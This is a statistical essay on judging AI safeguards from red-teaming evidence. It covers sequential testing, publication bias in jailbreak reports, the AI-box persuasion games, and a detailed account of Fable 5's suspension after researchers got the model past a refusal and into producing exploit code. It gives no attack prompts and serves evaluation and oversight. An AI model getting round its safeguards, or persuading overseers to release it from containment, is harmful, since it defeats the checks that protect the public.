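An evaluator might also stop the whole trial once the results look convincing. Patra and Jha simulated two-group trials of a reading app that had no effect, checking the results after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false alarm in 19.5% of trials within the first ten checks and in 37.6% by the end.

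An evaluator who plans the checks in advance can keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% by using stricter thresholds. Under one standard scheme, O'Brien–Fleming, a trial with a single halfway check stops there only if p is below about 0.005, and otherwise uses a threshold of about 0.048 at the end.

Other methods allow a check after every attempt. Suppose a developer claims a success rate of at most 5%, and the evaluator suspects 20%. The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and, after each attempt, multiplies it by the result's probability at a 20% success rate divided by its probability at 5%. A success multiplies the score by 4 and a failure by 0.84. If the developer's claim is true, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the trial runs. The evaluator can therefore reject the claim as soon as the score reaches 20, for instance after three successes in the first nine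 attempts. Statisticians call such a score an e-value. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) relates the method to a sequential test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s.

This freedom reduces power. Rejecting a rate of 20% or more in favour of 5% takes 18 straight failures with the score, whereas a fixed plan takes 14. Patra and Jha simulated trials of an app with a small real effect. By the time each group had 200 pupils, e-values had detected the effect in 21% of trials, compared with 52% for a test planned at that size.

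The simple score also assumes that attempts are independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) handles dependence by scoring whole blocks of related results. In red teaming, the natural block is all the results from one attacker.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to testers who choose each case based on earlier results. The method tests whether the system has a weakness of a stated size and, separately, whether a given tester would find one within a set budget. A system can fail the audit at any time, and in some simulations it did so after 15 to 25 cases. But Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before the tester has used the full budget, since an adaptive tester might still find a weakness later.

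Zhou and colleagues planted weaknesses in systems, and weak testing strategies often passed those systems anyway. How reassuring a pass is therefore depends on how strong the tester is. The researchers used programs as testers and leave testing with people to future work.

### The Bayesian view of stopping

Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts and only the last succeeds. If the plan was to make ten attempts, the probability of one success is 10p(1 − p)⁹. If the plan was to stop at the first success, the probability of stopping at attempt ten is p(1 − p)⁹. The factor of 10 doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when a Bayesian updates the prior, and both plans give the same posterior.

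When ten attempts produce a single success, on the tenth, the result of a significance test depends on whether the attacker planned to make ten attempts or to stop at the first success. If the true rate were 30%, one success or none in ten attempts would occur 15% of the time, but a first success at the tenth attempt or later would occur only 4% of the time. The same results are therefore significant evidence against a 30% rate, at the 5% level, only if the attacker planned to stop at the first success. Bayesians find it absurd that the attacker's unstated intentions should matter.

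Critics reply that a tester who can stop whenever the results look good will mislead people more often, and that the posterior doesn't limit how often. If true rates follow the prior, posterior probabilities are right on average no matter when the trial stops, but a poor prior removes this guarantee. Patra and Jha report that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data, keep false alarms rare only in certain conditions when testers can stop at any time. They advise simulating the error rates of Bayesian designs.

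A Bayesian analysis also needs the right model. Assuming one shared success rate would still give an estimate of about 46% from the group that quit after five failures. The analysis can ignore the stopping rule only if the decision to stop depended on recorded results. If attackers quit because of practice attempts that nobody logged, the stopping time carries information that the analysis has missed.

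### Many models and many kinds of harm

Comparing five models with each other takes ten comparisons, and repeating that for four kinds of harm takes 40. At the 5% significance level, about two of these would look significant even if all the models were equally strong. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.125% here. Distinguishing a 20% attack success rate from a 10% one would then take about 410 independent attempts per model instead of 196.

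Comparing more models requires even more observations per model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, compared 37 models in 666 pairs. With 100 observations per model, correcting for multiple comparisons raised the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after the correction would take about three times as many observations.

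The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. Patra and Jha simulated studies with 20 outcomes, three of which had real effects. Without correction, tests found 2.4 of the three on average, but 58% of studies had at least one false alarm. Bonferroni found 1.3 and reduced the share of studies with a false alarm to 4%, while Benjamini–Hochberg found 1.5 and reduced it to 11%. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for weaknesses that someone will retest, and Bonferroni suits a public claim that one product is safer than another. Either way, the largest observed difference is probably an overestimate and needs fresh attempts to confirm it.

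When data are scarce, it is better to choose one main comparison in advance and label the rest exploratory. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* took this approach and made no correction for multiple comparisons, which is reasonable for its single pooled test. It also cites the fact that the effect went in the same direction in five of six models as stronger evidence than any single comparison. On its own, this agreement is weak evidence, because at least five of six models would agree in either direction 22% of the time by chance.

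### Registering the plan

A dated plan lets readers check that the evaluator chose the main comparison before seeing the results, and helps prevent selective publication. It should state the decision, the target quantity, the success criterion, the goals, who attacks and for how long, the stopping rule, the smallest difference that matters, and the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends fixing the model version, so the plan should say what happens if the developer changes the system midway.

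The plan can change if the evaluator records the change and the reason. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* discloses running 144 trials per experiment instead of the 138 in its registered plan, a difference too small to worry about. Stopping at 90 because the result had just become significant would be much more serious. If publishing the goals would help attackers, the evaluator can deposit the full plan with a trusted third party and publish only its date and a version without the goals.

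## Correcting for successes that are published and failures that are not

A registered plan helps readers of a single trial, but someone judging a system from blog posts, papers and press reports sees only what attackers and developers chose to make public, and most of them registered no plan. If successes are more likely than failures to become public, the share of successes among public reports will exceed the true rate, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

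### A model of selective publication

Let p be the true one-attempt rate, s the chance that a success becomes public, and f the chance that a failure does. Public successes then make up sp of all attempts and public failures f(1 − p), so

published share of successes = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, and attackers publicize 90% of their successes but only 5% of their failures. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and 950 fail, and attackers publicize 45 of the successes and about 48 of the failures. Successes therefore make up 49% of the public reports, almost ten times the true rate.

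With q for the published share, solving the equation for p gives

p = q / [q + (s/f) × (1 − q)]

The two publication chances appear only as the ratio s/f, which is 18 here. If attackers became half as likely to publicize either a success or a failure, there would be half as many reports, but successes would still make up 49% of them.

Nobody can work out this ratio from the reports alone. A published share of 49% fits equally well with a true rate of 5% and a ratio of 18, a true rate of 49% and a ratio of 1, or a true rate of 0.1% and a ratio of about 950. More reports of the same kind would make the 49% more precise without ruling out any of these pairs. To choose between them, the evaluator needs information from outside the public record, such as the total number of attempts or the full results of a group of attackers tracked from the start.

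### One success among 5,000 unseen attempts

Often the public record consists of one success and no failures. What it means depends on how many attempts lie behind it:

chance of at least one public success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − sp)^N

If attackers publicize 90% of their successes, 5,000 attempts have a 98.9% chance of producing at least one public success at a true rate of 0.1%, and an almost 100% chance at a true rate of 50%. A public success therefore hardly helps to distinguish a very strong system from a very weak one. With only 20 attempts, the chance would be 1.8% at the lower rate and still almost 100% at the higher rate, so a public success would favour the higher rate by a factor of about 56.

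Readers seldom know whether the number of attempts is closer to 20 or 5,000. For a popular system, 5,000 is the safer guess, since one public bounty on Fable 5's safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts.

### How large the ratio is in medicine

Medical researchers have measured s and f in their own field, counting statistically significant results as successes and non-significant ones as failures. *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* pools studies that tracked what became of research projects. In four that followed projects from their beginning, researchers published 60% to 93% of significant results and 20% to 86% of non-significant ones. The pooled odds ratio was 2.4, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.9. This odds ratio is larger than s/f. For example, if researchers publish half of their non-significant results, an odds ratio of 2.4 means that they publish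 71% of their significant ones, so s/f is only 1.4.

For manuscripts that had already reached a journal, the odds ratio was 1.15, and its interval included 1. Much of the selection may therefore happen before submission, because researchers never write up their disappointing results, though the intervals overlap too much to be sure. The same is plausibly true of jailbreakers, who can post without an editor's approval.

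The ratio is far larger in abstracts, the part of a paper that most people read. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, analysed 326,060 results from abstracts in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. They estimate that a significant result was 11 to 21 times as likely to appear in an abstract as a non-significant one, or 7 to 25 times under their weakest assumptions. Some of the results missing from abstracts are in the body of the paper. In the Cochrane database of systematic reviews, where researchers expect less publication bias, the intervals for the ratio included 1, with upper limits between 2 and 3.

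Since the ratio varies this much between two sources in one field, an evaluator can't use a medical value for red teaming. A ratio well above 20 is plausible for social media, where someone whose jailbreak fails has almost nothing to post.

### What the tools of meta-analysis assume

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate, and statisticians have developed ways to check or correct it for missing studies. The most widely used is the funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its standard error. If publication doesn't depend on results, small studies should scatter evenly around the large ones. If small studies with unimpressive results are missing, the plot is lopsided.

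Mathur (2024) points out in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* that this reading assumes that publication favours large estimates rather than significant ones, and that the largest studies are not subject to selection at all. It also assumes that small and large studies measure the same thing, although a small trial may, for instance, use a more expensive and more effective treatment.

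That last assumption is especially doubtful in red teaming, where small studies tend to use experts and large ones tend to use crowds or software. Experts succeed more often, so the plot would be asymmetric even if every result were published. The textbook standard error also makes the plot asymmetric, because it makes low rates look more precise than high ones. With ten attempts, it is 14 percentage points for three successes and zero for none.

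In a selection model, the analyst writes down a rule for how a study's result affects its chance of publication, then estimates the rule and the true effects together. According to Mathur, most of these models assume that true effects are independent and follow a bell curve, and they can need many studies to work well. *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses* (Kicinski, 2013) applied one only to meta-analyses with at least 30 studies. Attack success rates often cluster near 0% or 100%, and several published rates may come from the same toolkit or team, so red-teaming data would violate both assumptions even with 30 studies to combine.

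Chen and colleagues could estimate a ratio from published results alone because each result has a z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A z-score beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. They assumed that once a z-score passes 2.1, its exact size no longer affects publication, so they could use the shape of the distribution above 2.1 to estimate how many smaller scores there should have been. A jailbreak attempt either succeeds or fails, so a list of attempts has no such shape to extrapolate from.

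Their analysis also shows how much selection inflates first estimates. They applied it to a 2019 trial outside their data, which had reported that a treatment cut the rate of a hospital infection by 30%, with a z-score of 2.22. After allowing for selection, the best estimate of that score was between 1.39 and 1.49, which corresponds to a cut of about 20%. An exact repeat of the trial would have a 31% to 33% chance of producing a significant result in the same direction.

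First reports of an attack can be inflated in the same way. Suppose many teams each make ten attempts with an attack whose true success rate is 20%, and only those with at least five successes publish. About 3% of the teams will publish, and their reported success rates will average 52%. Another team that repeats the attack will get 20% on average, and may wrongly conclude that the developer has fixed something.

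### Bounds over a range of ratios

When there are too few studies to estimate how strongly publication depends on results, the analyst can assume several levels of selection and report how the answer changes. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis for small meta-analyses. *A likelihood-based sensitivity analysis for addressing publication bias in meta-analysis* (2024) recommends trying several versions of the selection process, because the true one is hard to identify or even verify from published studies.

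For attempts that either succeed or fail, the calculation takes one line. Mathur describes the idea as reweighting: if one kind of result is three times as likely to be published, each published result of the other kind should count three times. Suppose an evaluator finds 20 independent public reports on a system, ten successes and ten failures. With a ratio of 3, the ten failures stand for 30, and the estimate is 10 out of 40. Applying the formula for p to both ends of the Wilson interval for 10 of 20 adds the sampling uncertainty:

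| Assumed s/f | Estimated true rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 56% to 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 3 | 25% | 12% to 44% |
| 18 | 5% | 2% to 12% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.3% |

An evaluator who considers any ratio from 3 to 100 plausible should report a range from 0.4% to 44%. The range is wide mainly because the ratio is unknown, and even with a thousand more reports it would still run from about 1% to 25%.

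It can be more useful to report the ratio at which a conclusion would change. In this example, the estimate stays above 10% as long as successes are less than nine times as likely as failures to become public. Readers can then decide whether a ratio of nine is believable.

Mathur's own proposal assumes the worst case, in which favourable results are almost infinitely more likely to be published, so the analyst drops them and combines only the rest. The method works even with few studies. In one example with eight studies of a heart risk, removing the three favourable ones lowered the estimated increase in risk from 37% to 18%, with an interval that included no increase. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* applied the method to 13 meta-analyses that had reported larger effects than later replications, and the worst-case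 estimates averaged about a third of the originals.

The method works only if the unfavourable studies still contain a measured effect. An evaluator could apply it to a set of published success rates by dropping the ones that made headlines. For single attempts, the method always gives an estimate of zero, because dropping the successes leaves only failures.

The correction fails altogether when only successes are public. With five public successes and no failures, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the published share is 55%. The corresponding bound on the true rate is 1.2% if successes are 100 times as likely to be published as failures (s/f = 100), and 0.12% if they are 1,000 times as likely. With no published failures, the record puts no upper limit on s/f, so the bound on the true rate can be arbitrarily close to zero.

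### Two records of the AI-box games

The best-known record of this kind is more than twenty years old and comes from the AI-box game, in which the target is a person. One player pretends to be an AI confined to a sealed computer. The other, the gatekeeper, can release the AI but has resolved not to. They talk by text chat, and the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily agrees to let the AI out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, devised the game to answer people who said that nothing an AI typed could persuade them to release it.

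Yudkowsky's page of rules listed two games from 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He played the AI in both games and won. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he wrote that he had played three more games but had never got around to adding them to the page. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped.

| Record | Wins as the AI | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson interval |
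|---|---|---|---|
| The page, two games | 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| The three unlisted games | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1% to 91% |
| All five games | 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |

Adding the missing games lowered the observed rate by 40 percentage points but hardly changed the interval. Someone who had calculated the interval in 2002 would have known that a true rate of 20% was possible, but few people calculate an interval for two wins out of two. One reader commented under the 2008 post that they had known only about the successes until then.

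The page listed two of the three wins and neither of the two losses. The missing win makes deliberate concealment less likely, and Yudkowsky disclosed the losses himself. Whatever the reason for the omissions, readers of the page saw only wins. His rules suggested that players announce each game and its stakes on a public forum beforehand, which would be a safeguard against such omissions.

### Secrecy, stakes and self-selected gatekeepers

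Even with all five games on record, 60% is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky's rules forbid both players to disclose anything except the outcome. His reason was that people who read how a gatekeeper had lost would insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. Since the rule covers wins and losses alike, it doesn't by itself bias the count. But outsiders can't check whether a win met the success criterion or how close a loss came. They have to rely on the gatekeeper, who loses money by announcing a defeat. A gatekeeper who wanted people to take the dangers of AI more seriously might have had reasons to concede other than being persuaded.

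The time allowed also matters. The rules set a minimum of two hours, and in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) corrected a correspondent who thought that both gatekeepers had given in within that time. The game against McFadzean had run to about four hours. The record on the page therefore shows that at most one of the two gatekeepers gave in within two hours.

The stakes changed as well. In 2002, Yudkowsky would have paid the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if he lost. For the later games, people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them ($5,000 in the example he quotes). A gatekeeper with that much to lose has a strong reason, unrelated to AI, to hold out.

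The gatekeepers changed too. In 2002, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing as a safety measure and couldn't imagine being persuaded. He wrote that the later gatekeepers seemed merely curious. Because the stakes and the kind of gatekeeper changed together, nobody can separate their effects. There isn't good evidence that the true success rate changed at all, since chance alone would split three wins at least this unevenly between the first two games and the last three 40% of the time.

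The omissions from the page made the record look too good, but stopping after two losses may have made the full record look too bad, because a player who quits when losing tends to end up with a share of wins below the true rate.

Yudkowsky was also the attacker in all five games. The results might support a rough estimate of how often he would have beaten similar gatekeepers, but they reflect only one person's persuasiveness, not that of people in general.

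### Tuxedage's seven games

The record of a second player, Tuxedage, is harder to reconstruct. He is a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong who posted about his games during 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins, but only one was for the AI side. In the other, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper, and the AI player conceded after 80 minutes.

| Date | Opponent | Tuxedage's role | Result |
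|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | Leotal | AI | Lost |
| About seven months later | Fjoelsvider | Gatekeeper | Won |
| About seven months later | SoundLogic | AI | Won |
| September 2013 | Two games | Probably AI | Lost both |
| By the end of 2013 | Two games | Probably AI | Won both |

That makes four wins and three losses, but Tuxedage gave his record at the end of 2013 as three wins and three losses. The totals agree if he left out his win as gatekeeper and played the AI in the last four games. Or he may have miscounted. If the first explanation is right, he won three of six games as the AI, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for his win rate is 12% to 88%.

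These games aren't comparable with Yudkowsky's. For the game against SoundLogic, Tuxedage changed the rules to bar gatekeepers from giving empty replies or doing something else during the conversation, which probably helped the AI player. He also set a price for future games, eventually $300 plus another $450 if he won, which limited his opponents to people willing to pay.

The two players' combined results, about half of them wins, are not a reliable estimate of how often AI players win. In a comment on his post, Tuxedage wrote that as far as he knew only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, out of "many many" games, and later added a link to one more win. SoundLogic had won every previous game as gatekeeper, so some of the unseen failures were losses to him. At that point there were five known wins for the AI side: three by Yudkowsky, one by Tuxedage and the one he linked to. Nobody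 kept count of the games played. If there were 50 in all, the AI's win rate would be 10%, and if there were 500, it would be 1%.

People draw two compatible conclusions from these games. The first is that a determined person can sometimes talk a resolute gatekeeper into opening the box. A single genuine win refutes the claim that nobody could be persuaded, however many losses there are. The second is that the record cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen, because the total number of games is unknown and the rules, stakes and gatekeepers kept changing. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

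### When failures are public and successes are not

Attackers gain from publicizing successful attacks, but developers have the opposite incentive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers like to boast when their models withstand outside testers, and that admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. For results that pass through a developer, s/f may therefore be less than 1.

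Contracts can also keep findings unpublished. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms under which Anthropic's participants may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without Anthropic's express consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. If a jailbreak also works on another company's model, the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to warn that company.

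An NDA that hides successes and failures equally does not bias the published success rate. The bias arises because the developer decides which results to release. Suppose a developer's testers succeed on 5% of attempts, and the developer publishes 10% of the successes and half of the failures. Successes then make up about 1% of the published results, about a fifth of the true rate.

Combining reports from attackers and developers gives a share of successes that depends on the mix of sources. If independent attackers with the earlier ratio of 18 and this developer's testers made equal numbers of attempts, successes would make up 8.7% of all public results. This is fairly close to the true 5%, but only by luck, since a different mix could put the share anywhere from 1% to 49%. An evaluator should therefore keep the two kinds of report separate and assume a different range of ratios for each.

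Developers don't always use this power to hide breaks. Anthropic published the two jailbreaks from its Fable 5 bounty and reported that four participants beat its public challenge in 2025. Its newer channel for cyber jailbreaks, opened after the suspension of Fable 5, requires no NDA and lets finders publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the channel pays nothing and covers only one kind of harm.

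NDAs can also change who takes part. In online discussions of an OpenAI bounty, one person wrote that the subject was well within their interests but that signing an NDA was a lot to ask. If skilled people stay away for this reason, a bounty with no successful attacks is weaker evidence of strong safeguards, even if the developer publishes every result.

Other breaks are never counted. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak, including screenshots of seriously harmful answers, and received only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence.

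### Registries, denominators and a clearinghouse

A registry lists tests before their results are known, so readers can count the tests whose results are never published. Suppose developers and outside testers register 40 tests and publish results for 25, of which 10 found a break. A reader who saw only the published results would calculate a rate of 40%. The registry shows that 15 results are missing, so the share of registered tests that found a break must be between 25% (10 of 40, if none of the missing tests found one) and 63% (25 of 40, if all of them did), whatever the reason those results were not published.

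A registry covers only people who agree to register. Hobbyists won't, and a developer that runs automated tests every day might reveal unreleased products by listing them. A developer could also run a private pilot first and register only the tests it expects to pass. These problems are smaller for formal evaluations that a developer cites in public. Counting such claims only if the test was registered would cover the cases where readers most need a registry.

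A developer or contest organizer can report how many people attacked, for how many hours, how many attempts they made and how many of those succeeded, without releasing any prompts. If every attempt has a recorded outcome, the ratio s/f is no longer needed. Even partial information helps. For example, if there are ten confirmed public successes in a known total of 5,000 attempts, at least 0.2% of those attempts succeeded.

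Developers can easily inflate the total number of attempts, though. If experts succeed on 10 of 1,000 attempts and the developer adds 99,000 automated attempts that have no chance of success, the rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. Developers should therefore report separate counts for each kind of attacker and each version of the system.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to collect jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited time for repairs, it would help the people who found the jailbreaks publish their findings, and it would release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. They base the idea on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988.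 In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

They also propose narrower NDAs that would still cover full prompts and harmful answers but would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could inform governments and other affected companies.

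Google doubts that disclosure programs suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks by using a few examples. Even where Google is right, a slow fix is no reason to leave a jailbreak out of the statistics. The fear of liability is harder to answer, because a clearinghouse would create the records that worry developers' lawyers. A central collection of working jailbreaks would also be a valuable target for thieves.

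Someone can check results even when the methods are kept secret. Tuxedage let the gatekeeper from his first game read the transcript of his win over SoundLogic and confirm that both players had followed the rules. A former opponent is not an ideal auditor, as Tuxedage partly acknowledged, but a clearinghouse could check transcripts more independently.

The proposal has a more basic gap for estimating success rates, because a clearinghouse that receives only jailbreaks records no failures. If reports about a model doubled in a year, its safeguards might have weakened, or twice as many people might have attacked it. The clearinghouse would also need records of unsuccessful searches, with the hours spent and the version attacked. Few people will file these records unpaid, and bounties that reward only jailbreaks give them no reason to. Paying a random sample of registered attackers for complete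 logs, whether or not they succeed, would cost more per jailbreak found, but it would give evaluators a direct estimate of both p and the ratio s/f.

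## What a single publicized break shows

One public success refutes the claim that nobody can get past a system's safeguards, provided someone has confirmed that the output was forbidden and came from the system as released. It can't show how often the system breaks, who else could break it or what resources they would need. A specialist team that works for three weeks and an amateur who gets lucky in a minute can produce the same headline.

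### How far one break should change an estimate

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio. Here it is the chance of seeing the break if the safeguards are weak, divided by the chance of seeing it if they are strong. It acts on the odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of weak safeguards afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

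A ratio of 1 changes nothing. Suppose that attackers need an average of 1 hour to find a narrow break in weak safeguards and 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Against strong safeguards they need 20 hours and 5,000 hours. If breaks occur at a constant rate, and a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the safeguards are weak, the results are:

| News | Chance if weak | Chance if strong | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new chance of "weak" |
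|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow break within 100 hours | 100% | 99.3% | 1.007 | 20.1% |
| Universal jailbreak within 100 hours | 99.3% | 2.0% | 50 | 93% |
| Universal jailbreak within 20,000 hours | 100% | 98.2% | 1.02 | 20.3% |
| No universal jailbreak in 100 hours | 0.7% | 98.0% | 0.007 | 0.2% |

A narrow break provides almost no evidence, because attackers nearly always find one in both kinds of safeguards. A universal jailbreak is strong evidence of weakness only if it is found early. "Early" should be measured in hours of attack rather than days since release, because people could spend 20,000 hours attacking a popular model within days.

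The same thing happens with measured success rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If someone made a single attempt on one of these models without knowing which, a success would be about 4 times as likely if the model were Gemini than if it were Astra. With 500 independent attempts, at least one success would be only 1.001 times as likely.

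Publicity can weaken the evidence further. If journalists cover 90% of universal jailbreaks of systems with a strong reputation but only 30% of those of other systems, and reputations are accurate, the ratio of 50 in the table falls to about 17.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would give the public those abilities.

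On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a report in which its researchers got past the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

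CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

### What the demonstration contained

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it with her. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a first request to examine the code. The researchers then got it to work on the flaws and, in several manual steps, turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and doesn't count it as a bypass.

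Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, described a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. But Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cited people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said these centred on "proofs of concept", code that shows how a flaw can be exploited. Security teams use such code to understand and fix flaws, but it is closer to an attack than a list of flaws is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the model had produced exploit code in one case.

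Anthropic also tested whether the jailbreak had given the researchers anything new. It found that Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could spot the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the outputs in the report gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

These tests are good evidence about the outputs in the report, but weaker evidence about what else the method could do. A test on known and planted flaws can't show whether the same method would find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. To learn that, someone would have to try the method on much harder targets. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has described only tests that reproduced Amazon's results.

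Officials gave a far more alarming account. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. Several important claims therefore rest on one side's word:

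| Claim | Source | Other side's account |
|---|---|---|
| The workaround opened Mythos 5's full cyber abilities | Administration officials | Anthropic says it unlocked only routine defensive work |
| Weaker models could reproduce the results | Anthropic's own tests | Officials say no other model reaches the level that worries them |
| Anthropic brushed off the warning | Officials and unnamed sources | A source close to Anthropic says it never refused to fix anything |
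| The government allowed 90 minutes to withdraw the models and gave no details | Sources at or close to Anthropic | An official says the two sides had already talked for hours |
| Government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary confirmed a joint review but did not repeat that description |

Moussouris supports Anthropic's account of what the report contained. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so she isn't simply an ally of the company. But she received the report from Anthropic and believed she was its only outside reader.

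### How much the report revealed about the safeguards

If Anthropic and Moussouris describe the report correctly, it belongs in the first row of the likelihood-ratio table. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks, and the public bounty had already produced two. A narrow break is also consistent with Anthropic's statement that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

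If the officials are right, the report is closer to an early universal jailbreak and should change a reader's opinion a lot. The likelihood ratio shows that the disagreement over what the report contained matters much more than the fact that a break occurred, though it can't be used to tell which of the two accounts is right.

At launch, Anthropic had already acknowledged that AISI had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. Strong safeguards should seldom give way within days, so this progress is better evidence of weakness than a narrow break is.

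### The new classifier and its false alarms

Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests, to stop the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the information obtained may be too sparse to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%. Both figures apply only to that technique. An attacker making 100 independent tries would have about a 63% chance of getting past a 99% block at least once, but about a 10% chance against a 99.9% block.

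The drawback is more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more, but even a small rate can affect many people. Suppose one coding session in 10,000 involves misuse, and a classifier flags 99% of those sessions and 1% of the innocent ones. In a million sessions, it would flag 99 that involve misuse and about 10,000 that don't. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards as a whole activated in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

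Anthropic has since changed its safeguards to let users of Claude Opus 5, released in July, and Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. Much of what Amazon demonstrated would therefore no longer count as a break, although Anthropic still aims to block the writing of exploits. This change would reduce the number of reported breaks even if the safeguards were no stronger.

### Acting on one report

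An official deciding whether to suspend a model has to weigh the possible harm as well as its probability. Suppose a suspension does 10 units of harm, and a serious vulnerability left open for the same period would do 1,000. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of such a vulnerability is above 1%. An official who thinks the harmless explanation is far more likely, but gives the alarming one a 5% chance, should still suspend the model, because the expected harm from waiting is 50 units, compared with 10 from suspending.

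This argument would also have justified suspending the model on release day if the official already saw a 5% chance of a serious hole then. A narrow break with a likelihood ratio of 1.007 would raise that chance only to 5.03%. Anyone defending a suspension after the report but not before it has to point to something new besides the existence of a narrow break.

The order had some possible justifications. The officials' description of the workaround would be new and alarming if they had good grounds for it. Several companies had apparently raised similar concerns, so the method might spread. Officials also objected to Anthropic's response, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would not have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A developer that is slow to fix vulnerabilities is more dangerous whatever the attack success rate,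 but Anthropic's side disputes that it was slow. A suspension is also reversible, so it can allow time to investigate.

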